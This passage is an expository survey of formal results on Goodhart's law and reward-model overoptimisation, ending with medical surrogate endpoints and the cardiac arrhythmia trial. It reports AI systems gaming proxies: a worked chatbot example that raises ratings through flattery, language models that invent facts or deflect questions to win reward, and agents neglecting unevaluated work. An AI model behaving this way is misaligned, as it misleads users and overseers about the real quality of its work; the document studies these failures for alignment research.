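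One such assumption is that large errors are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. For example, suppose the target is still standard normal, but the error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for all x ≥ 1. The next table compares the average target among systems above a minimum score.

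| Minimum score | Average target with normal error | Average target with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With power-law error, mild selection improves the target, but strong selection loses almost all of the improvement. The error exceeds 10 in one system in a thousand, while the target exceeds 10 in fewer than one in 10²³. Nearly every system that scores above 10 therefore does so because its error is large, and its target is close to average.

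Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the target and the error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that the target's tail is sufficiently lighter. Under these conditions, the average target among systems scoring above a threshold returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. This outcome, which they call "catastrophic", is no worse on average than choosing a system at random.

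They also prove a converse for independent errors whose tails are lighter than exponential, such as normal errors. If the target has no upper limit, its average under such errors grows without limit as the threshold rises.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model, writing G for the target, M for the score and ξ for the error. It examines the correlation between score and target among the highest-scoring systems. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation is close to zero, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* if it is negative, so that further selection is harmful.

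They find that the outcome depends on the distributions:

- With a normal target and a normal error, the correlation among the top scores falls to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If the target lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average target rises to a plateau and stays there.
- If the target lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average target rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its value without selection.
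- If both follow power laws and the target has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide.

In the power-law case, the correlation is negative even though the error is independent of the target. A system with a lower target value needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, errors that must be larger to reach the threshold also tend to exceed it by more. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to systems with lower target values.

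El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on safe selection from the power-law case. If the correlation between score and target is ρ in the whole population, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.90 allows selecting only about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 allows about the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures do not apply to normally distributed errors, which allow far stronger selection.

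### When the error depends on the target

Selecting on the score can fail to raise the target's average value at all when errors are independent, but it can lower that average only when errors are dependent.

Suppose one in every thousand answers tricks a grader, and these answers have a quality of −2 but get a score of 10. The other answers have a standard normal quality and get scores equal to their quality. Across all answers, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.93. Answers that score above 2 have an average quality of about 2.2, so moderate selection works well. But almost every answer that scores above 5 is a trick, and the average quality there is almost exactly −2. The error is never larger than 12, so light-tailed errors don't prevent this failure when large errors occur mainly in bad answers.

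El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting for a high proxy score can do unlimited damage to the target. In their construction, the error has the same mean and variance at every value of the target, but its tail is heavier when the target is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average target value among the selected items falls towards minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the system's settings underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings, scores on the test and scores with the simulated users had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best test score got 61,099 on the test but only 986 with the simulated users, while another setting would have scored 56,539 with them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider this suggestive rather than compelling evidence because the model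 is so simple.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and revises the categories. It still uses G for the target, M for the score and ξ for the error.

| Case | Correlation of score and target among the highest scores | Average target among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
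| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. A bounded target with independent power-law error is a strong case by the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but a weak case by the 2025 definition, because the target returns to its average rather than its minimum. Two independent normal variables are a benign case by the 2025 definition because the expected target still grows as s/2, even though the top scores differ so little from one another that the correlation among them disappears.

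For normal variables that may depend on each other, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average target among systems scoring above a high threshold s is approximately

s · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. They conclude that dependence does not change the benign result, but they assume that the target has a larger variance than the error, which ensures that a + c is positive. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −s/4, and a higher score means a lower target. Even then, nothing collapses under pressure. With normal variables the slope is the same at every score, so this proxy pointed the wrong way from the start.

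In their heavy-tailed example, the target is never negative and has an average of 1, and systems with small targets tend to have large errors. In one version, the average target among systems that score above 20 is about 0.0025. Surprisingly, the target falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because of how the example links the target and the error. Tail weight alone is therefore not enough to rank proxies by danger unless the errors are independent of the target.

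### A geometric explanation

Random error can explain why a target might rise and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives another explanation, which is geometric and involves no noise in either the proxy or the target.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each policy is a point in space and each reward function is a direction. The points for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along that face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

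Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot can vary its helpfulness x from 0 to 1 and its flattery y from 0 to 4. User ratings give it a proxy reward of 2x + y, but its true value is 2x − y, so more flattery raises the reward and lowers the true value.

| Stage of training | Helpfulness | Flattery | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpfulness reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
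| Flattery reaches its limit | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

At first, training increases helpfulness twice as fast as flattery, so the target improves. Once the chatbot is as helpful as it can be, training can raise the proxy only by increasing flattery, which lowers the target.

The angle between the two reward directions is about 53 degrees here. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, the target always improves until training reaches the first face. After that, a smaller angle makes the target less likely to fall, but a fall becomes more likely as training continues, because at each new face training has to follow a direction less closely aligned with the proxy.

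Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, their rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below the sine of that angle times the steepest possible gain. For the chatbot, the steepest gain is √5, or about 2.24, and the sine of 53 degrees is 0.8, so the threshold is about 1.79. The gain along the flattery face is 1, so training stops at the peak, where the target is 1.5. A developer who knew that the angle was at most 25 degrees could safely continue, because no reward function that close to the proxy decreases along this face.

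They tested the explanation on small simulated environments such as grids and randomly connected mazes. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. This percentage depends on how they generated the pairs of reward functions, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

The stopping rule prevented the fall in every run. However, it stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle would start to fall, even if the true one would keep rising. In the experiments, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer sets the limit on the angle too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

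### Experiments with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models in 2022. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model against its ratings. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and checking it against people at every stage is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the result on the gold model as often as they liked.

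They measured optimisation pressure by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers P has moved from the original distribution Q. It is the average of log(P/Q) over answers from P, in nats. For example, keeping only answers from the top 1% of the original distribution gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 60,000 answers give only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning can produce larger divergences. In a post on best-of-n sampling, OpenAI reported that in the settings it had studied by then, such as summarisation, the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats of reinforcement learning.

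Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

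Larger proxies and more training data made the fall less severe. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner.

These results conflict with the simplest error model, under which the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to regressional Goodhart, and the later fall, which β governs, mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may be better in the training data, and a proxy that learns this will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating to more capable ones. The gold model stands in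 for people, so the experiment does not measure any difference between its ratings and what people want.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, hoping to keep the language model close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they suspect this result is sensitive to the training settings.

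Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's scores follow the power law from the earlier table, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy that gives such an answer 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by more than 10 with a divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by more than 10, but the divergence drops to about 0.0003 nats. In general, a policy can reach any average score with as small a divergence as we like. If the high scores come from errors and the target is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the original model on the target.

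This does not happen when scores are normally distributed, because a divergence of K nats can raise their average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and target are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the target grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would reward unusually highly. Producing their highest-reward text 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. For these models, a policy is therefore unlikely to get a high reward at low divergence through rare, enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues add that independence probably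 fails in practice, so light tails do not make a reward model safe to optimise. Even if a bad policy exists, training would not necessarily find it.

### Later work on reward models

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred replaces the gold score. Overoptimisation therefore still occurred without a separate reward model. A correction that discouraged long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

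Another response is to collect new human feedback during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k if the constants stayed the same in every round, so each additional round would help less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains.

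Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. The preprint *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The divergence limits how far the model can move towards better answers, and the number of comparisons limits how well it can identify them. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

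Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. They did not test it with human judgements or with a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

Equally accurate proxies can fail in different ways when a model is optimised against them. In the preprint *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models against two equally accurate reward models, neither of which checked facts. One rewarded confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Across the experiments, 41% to 66% of the increase in the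 proxy reward was not matched by an increase in the gold reward, which levelled off.

### What the models assume

The formal versions of Goodhart's law rest on three assumptions:

- The target stays fixed. The models above treat T as a function of the system alone and leave out any change in θ, such as a new mix of requests.
- The proxy and the target go together at first. In the geometric account, this means an angle of less than 90 degrees. A proxy that has never had any connection with the target is a bad measure from the start, so pressure has no relationship to break.
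- Somebody puts pressure on the proxy, by selecting systems, training them or rewarding people for high scores.

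## Determining a target and being safe to maximise

Whether a score determines a target is independent of whether the score is safe to maximise. Suppose a patient can take one, two or three tablets of a drug, which would bring her health to 1, 2 or 0 respectively. The number of tablets determines her health exactly, but taking the most tablets leaves her least healthy. Now suppose the record of a race between three runners lists only the winner. The record does not determine how fast the other two were, but a coach who picks the winner will get the fastest runner.

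### Four cases with three options

A score is *safe to maximise* over a set of options if every option with the highest score also has the highest target value. A score may or may not determine the target, and may or may not be safe to maximise. All four combinations are possible with three options.

| Scores | Targets | Does the score determine the target? | Is the score safe to maximise? |
|---|---|---|---|
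| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | No | No |

The second row is the drug example and the third is the race example. A doctor who knows how health depends on the number of tablets can avoid the harm by aiming for two tablets instead of the maximum. In the fourth row, the scores are not enough to identify the best option, because a worse option has the same score.

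Even when maximising a score is safe, some smaller increases may not be. Suppose three options have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and target values of 1, 0 and 2, respectively. The third option has both the highest score and the highest target value, but moving from the first option to the second raises the score while lowering the target value from 1 to 0.

### When a higher score is never worse

People often want to use scores to compare any two systems, not only to find the best one. This requires that whenever one system scores at least as high as another, its target value is also at least as high. This holds for every pair of systems in the domain if and only if T = h(S) for some nondecreasing function h.

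If such an h exists, the claim follows. Conversely, suppose the claim holds and two systems have equal scores. Each score is at least as high as the other, so each target is at least as high as the other, and the targets must be equal. The target is therefore a function h of the score. If one system has a higher score than another, the claim implies that its target is at least as high, so h never decreases.

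This condition therefore includes factorisation and adds a direction. The race record fails it because the two losing runners have equal scores but different speeds.

A change of objective can also break the condition. If half of all requests are about coding, the failure rate of any model in the earlier example is one minus its score, so a higher score always means a lower failure rate. If 90% of requests are about coding, model A, which scores 0.90, fails on 3.6% of all requests. A model that fails on 13% of coding requests and 1% of medical requests scores higher, at 0.93, but fails on 11.8% of all requests.

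### Hackable pairs

A proxy and a target form a *hackable* pair if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) introduced this definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which is separate from the work on reward learning discussed earlier. In the 2022 paper, the proxy and the target are both reward functions, and a policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

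Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy close enough to it. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, then either they are *equivalent* on it, meaning they rank all its policies in the same order, or at least one of them is *trivial* on it, meaning it gives every policy in the set the same value.

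The reason lies in the geometric account by Karwowski and colleagues, where policies are points and reward functions are directions. Let u and v be two different directions, each of length 1, with an angle φ between them. A small step along u − v raises the first reward in proportion to 1 − cos φ and lowers the second by the same amount. This holds even if φ is only one degree. No such step exists if the directions are the same, which makes the rewards equivalent, or if one reward has no direction, which makes it trivial.

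Skalse, Howe and colleagues show, however, that a finite set of policies can allow unhackable pairs in which neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent. For example, suppose an agent can follow only three policies, with proxy values of 1, 1 and 2 and target values of 0, 1 and 2, as in the race. No switch between them raises the proxy and lowers the target, so the pair is unhackable.

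The protection disappears if the agent can choose between policies at random. If it follows the first policy nine times out of ten and the third policy otherwise, its average proxy value is 1.1 and its average target value is 0.2. Compared with the second policy, the proxy is 0.1 higher and the target is 0.8 lower.

Later papers sometimes omit these conditions. Cross and colleagues, for example, summarise the result as showing that essentially no unhackable pairs exist, without mentioning equivalent rewards or finite sets of policies. The theorem also does not imply that training will make the harmful change. In the earlier chatbot example, the proxy and the target were hackable from the start, yet training raised the target's value until the chatbot was as helpful as it could be.

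### Trading away what a proxy omits

A proxy that leaves out an attribute cannot determine a target that depends on that attribute. Maximising the proxy need not cause harm, because lowering the attribute does not in itself raise the proxy. It becomes dangerous when lowering the attribute frees resources that can raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each with a lower limit. True utility rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on only some of them. A cost function that also rises with every attribute limits which states are possible. They prove that if an optimiser converges to a possible state with the highest proxy value, that state has every attribute that the proxy omits at its lower limit.

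To see why, suppose an omitted attribute is still above its lower limit. Lowering it slightly reduces the cost and leaves the proxy unchanged. The optimiser can then increase an attribute that the proxy counts without exceeding the original cost. This raises the proxy, so the original state did not have the highest proxy value.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. The optimiser instead ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

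| Starting state | Utility at the start | Utility after maximising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

Driving beauty to zero is harmful from the first starting state, but slightly better than doing nothing from the second. The theorem about lower limits therefore implies harm only under a further condition.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called *compactness*. For every utility level, the states that meet the cost limit and have at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. They prove that optimisation can then push utility below any chosen level, provided the lower limit of some omitted attribute is low enough. Neth objects that the limits may not be low enough in practice. For example, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 may be unable to have less than zero beauty. Compactness also rules out every utility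 function with a minimum value, although a proxy can fail even when utility has a minimum.

Neth suggests two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best possible state, some omitted attribute is above its lower limit. Maximising the proxy then never leads to a best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower limit now, and every possible state with that attribute at its limit is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

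In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting states, but Actual Balance holds only from the first. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the theorem shows that the optimiser will drive the attribute to its limit, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than the present. Neth defends the condition by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, a judgement someone has to make case by case.

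Including every attribute in the proxy does not remove the problem. In Neth's example, the proxy 20x + y counts both happiness and beauty, but its maximum is still at a happiness of 4.25 and a beauty of 0. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for bounded sets of possible states. If a *Pareto-optimal* state, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, has a low true utility, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead a strong optimiser to a state at least that bad.

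### Work that nobody evaluates

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), a preprint, studies an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and formatting. More effort improves a quality, but with diminishing returns. An evaluation covers only some of the qualities. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to what its designer wants.

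They prove that if every quality gets some effort, the agent puts less into each unevaluated quality than would be best for the designer. The agent's division of effort is also worth less to the designer than the ideal division of the same total effort.

For example, suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The total effort is 1, λ is one half, and the evaluation covers only the first quality, with the same weight the designer gives it. The ideal is to spend half the effort on each, for a total quality of about 1.41. The agent gives the second quality half the weight of the first, so it spends 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, for a total of about 1.34. The unevaluated quality is 37% below its ideal level, but the total is only 5% lower.

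If the agent had a quarter more effort and divided it in the same proportions, the total would be 1.50, more than the original amount of effort would produce if divided ideally. An agent can therefore neglect unevaluated qualities, as the proposition predicts, while its work keeps improving.

Wang and Huang also prove that evaluations cover a shrinking share of qualities as agents get more tools. Suppose each tool adds one quality to check and each pair of tools adds another. There are then 55 qualities to check with ten tools and 5,050 with a hundred. An evaluator who can check five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. In general, the share approaches zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

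They also claim that the distortion itself grows without bound. They assume that lower coverage always means greater distortion, but their first proposition does not establish this, because most of the unchecked combinations of tools might hardly matter.

### One wrong value among 1,000

Cross and colleagues calculate how accurate an AI's values must be to rule out the worst outcome. Their simplest model has finitely many states, and people and the AI each assign every state a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that people and the AI disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI's value function is *catastrophic* if sufficiently strong optimisation always leads to the states that people value least.

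The next table applies their thresholds to 1,000 states, assuming that people use at least three different values.

| States that people value at 1 | Smallest β that allows a catastrophic value function |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.010 |
| 49 | 0.050 |

If people consider no state perfect, a single error is enough to make the AI choose a bad one, as with the train crash that it valued at 1.0. The guarantee then has to rule out every error. If people consider 49 states perfect, the AI is certain to choose a bad state only if it also values each of those 49 below 1, which makes 50 errors in total.

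Allowing small differences in value does not help when states vary continuously. Whatever the tolerance, if the test permits any nonzero rate of larger disagreements, some catastrophic value function passes it. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike in value at the worst state, which changes the values of very few other states by more than the tolerance.

The rate of agreement can also make a harmless value function look dangerous. An AI that halves every value disagrees with people about every state except those worth 0. It still ranks all the states correctly, though, and an optimiser's choice depends on which states rank highest.

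Such errors may still be rare. Suppose there is one worst state, people value the best state at 0.9, and the AI gets exactly one randomly chosen state wrong. If the wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability that the AI values the worst state most is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Real errors might be concentrated in untested states, which could make the probability much higher. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it would require a probability distribution over the AI's possible value functions, which their model does not include.

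### How much a designer must specify

The result from Marklund and colleagues mentioned earlier sets an upper limit on how much information a proxy can contain about the designer's objective. Another of their theorems gives the amount it must contain to avoid catastrophe.

They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about the objective. The first also knows nothing about its environment. It resembles a robot with untrained controls, which falls over and does little good or harm. The second understands its environment perfectly and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two agents' expected results.

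The theorem uses two other numbers. Let p be the highest average probability with which a capable agent could deliberately bring about any one outcome. Let q be the second agent's expected result plus half its standard deviation. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true objective, where

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

With V = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits (less than 300 kilobytes) if p is one in a million, and about 290 terabytes if p is one in 10¹⁵. Marklund and colleagues expect p to be extremely small for real agents because an outcome in their model can be a record of everything an agent observes. They conclude that the required information would be impractical to supply, but nobody has measured p for a real system.

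The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one train crash is bad provides no information about any other crash. In a second theorem, a designer can learn the value of a whole group of similar outcomes at once, but this provides no information about other groups. If human values follow general patterns, a designer might need far less information than either theorem requires.

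Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for agents with limited capabilities. The agent starts from the best policies it could choose without any information about the objective, and a KL penalty keeps it close to them. If these policies sometimes differ in their true value, then for any positive limit on the number of bits about the objective, some proxy within the limit and some level of optimisation pressure give a better expected result than the starting point.

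Marklund and colleagues say more broadly that the right constraint on capabilities "yields valuable outcomes". The theorem guarantees only that some improvement is possible, which could be very small, and does not show how to find the proxy or the right amount of pressure.

### A guarantee from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proves a guarantee that a developer can calculate for a given proxy. The guarantee starts from a reference policy, such as a language model before optimisation. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the target under this policy, and suppose r is positive.

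They measure the distance to a new policy by the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². If P and Q are the frequencies of a situation under the new policy and the reference policy, χ² is the average of (P/Q − 1)² over situations from the reference policy. If the new policy raises the average proxy by a standard deviations, the average target changes by at least

(a − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations.

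To prove this, scale the proxy S and the target T to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Then S = rT + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average of Z by at most √χ². Any increase in the average of S beyond what Z can account for must come from T.

We can test the guarantee on the earlier example in which one answer in a thousand tricks a grader and the correlation is about 0.93. Keeping only a fraction f of the answers gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/f − 1.

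| Answers kept | χ² | Rise in proxy | Guaranteed change in target | Actual change in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 41 | 2.56 | At least +0.26 | +2.19 |
| Score above 5 | 999 | 9.53 | At least −2.02 | −1.99 |

All changes are in standard deviations. The guarantee is very conservative under moderate selection, but under strong selection it correctly allows for the failure and almost exactly matches its size.

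Chi-squared divergence can also be large when KL divergence is small. In the heavy-tailed example based on the work of Kwa and colleagues, a policy raises the probability of an answer from one in a billion to 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty, and report that it prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four realistic settings, including training on human feedback.

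To use the guarantee, a developer has to know r, which requires measuring the target under the reference policy. This is difficult when the important errors are rare. A developer who checks 100 answers in the grading example has a 90% chance of seeing no tricks. In that case, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the developer would wrongly conclude from the formula that the target rises as fast as the proxy.

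### How far to optimise

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. A trained model never satisfies its training objective perfectly, because its capacity, data and training time are limited, and the objective never captures exactly what the developer wants. Further optimisation may help or harm, depending on how common extreme errors are. Developers cannot predict when it will become harmful, because they cannot write down their true goal and so cannot determine in advance how common those errors are.

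Trained models and their objectives are clearly imperfect, but imperfection alone does not imply harm. The earlier results on tails show that a target can keep rising under selection even when the proxy contains errors. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default" because a proxy leaves so many aspects of human preferences unconstrained. They acknowledge that the results on tails have been proved only for specific families of distributions. Uncertainty about the tails justifies caution, especially if a mistake could lead to an irreversible loss of control, as they fear, but it isn't evidence that the harmful case is the likely one.

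Neth defends the weaker conclusion that maximising a fixed proxy eventually turns bad under plausible conditions. People can still benefit from a proxy if they don't optimise it too hard. One remedy is to change the proxy during optimisation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, again assuming compactness, that an optimiser reaches the best state if the proxy always covers the attributes to which utility is most and least sensitive, relative to their cost, and all other attributes stay fixed. Neth replies that someone who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy.

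Neth finds it more realistic to stop whenever things get worse, look for a better proxy, and start again. This requires knowing only whether the target is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the damage may appear late or have some other cause.

The model of omitted attributes is open to dispute because it builds in trade-offs. It assumes that increasing any attribute takes resources and that the optimiser can adjust each one separately. But real agents choose actions, and one action often changes many attributes together. If a recommendation system can't increase engagement without also offering more varied content, leaving variety out of its proxy does no damage.

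A more capable system might find a way to raise the proxy score without achieving the target, so a proxy that is accurate enough for today's system may not be accurate enough for its successor. But methods for learning what people want may also improve. These theorems do not show whether proxies will improve faster than the required accuracy rises, which is an empirical question.

Neth responds that correlations tend to disappear under optimisation because an optimiser gains by cutting whatever its proxy does not measure. This is a good explanation when cutting the unmeasured attribute is possible and saves resources. Someone has to check both conditions for each system.

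A proof that a score does not determine a target cannot settle this dispute. If two models have equal scores and different failure rates, the score cannot identify the safer one, but raising the score may still make every model safer. Goodhart's law also cannot establish that a score was informative before anyone optimised it. Keeping a test secret so that nobody can train a model on it removes the pressure on the score, but models A, B and C would still have equal scores on a secret test that averages the same two failure rates.

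## Proxies under intervention: surrogate endpoints and policy

A medical trial that measures survival can take years, so researchers often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call the quick measurement a *surrogate endpoint* and the outcome that matters, such as survival, the *true endpoint*. The surrogate is a proxy S, and the true endpoint is the target T.

A trial adds a treatment, Z, which can change S, T and the relation between them. Even if S predicts T very well among untreated patients, it may predict T poorly among patients who take the drug.

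### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for a true endpoint only if a valid test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on S is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on T. His main criterion for this is, in simplified form,

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

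Once we know a patient's surrogate, learning which treatment she had adds no information about her outcome. This resembles statistical sufficiency, with the treatment as the redundant information. Prentice's own version concerns death rates over time, and the surrogate S is the whole history of the measurement up to each moment.

The criterion works because the chance of any outcome under a treatment is an average over the values of the surrogate:

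P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s) · P(S = s | Z), summed over s.

If two treatments produce the same distribution of S, the right-hand side is the same for both, so T has the same distribution too. Two treatments can therefore produce different distributions of T only if they also produce different distributions of S.

A difference in S implies a difference in T only if two more conditions hold. The surrogate must predict the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could change S without changing the outcome. The changes in S must also not cancel out, as they would if a drug lowered some patients' blood pressure and raised others', leaving the average risk the same.

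Prentice's criterion is weaker than factorisation. If S determines T by the same rule for treated and untreated patients, the criterion holds. It can also hold when patients with the same blood pressure live for very different lengths of time, as long as the distribution of those times is the same under every treatment.

Whether it holds depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice expects that some measure of blood pressure could be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs, which work through a different mechanism.

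His main example is breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two competing requirements. It must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis have the same risk whether or not they went for screening.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

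Some heart attack survivors have frequent ventricular premature beats, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the trial required patients to have had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and to have at least six premature beats an hour. They had mild symptoms or none. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and recorded their heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 patients, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the main trial, in which the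 investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

Every patient in the main trial had therefore already responded well on the surrogate. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part early, after an average follow-up of 10 months. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals from the final analysis.

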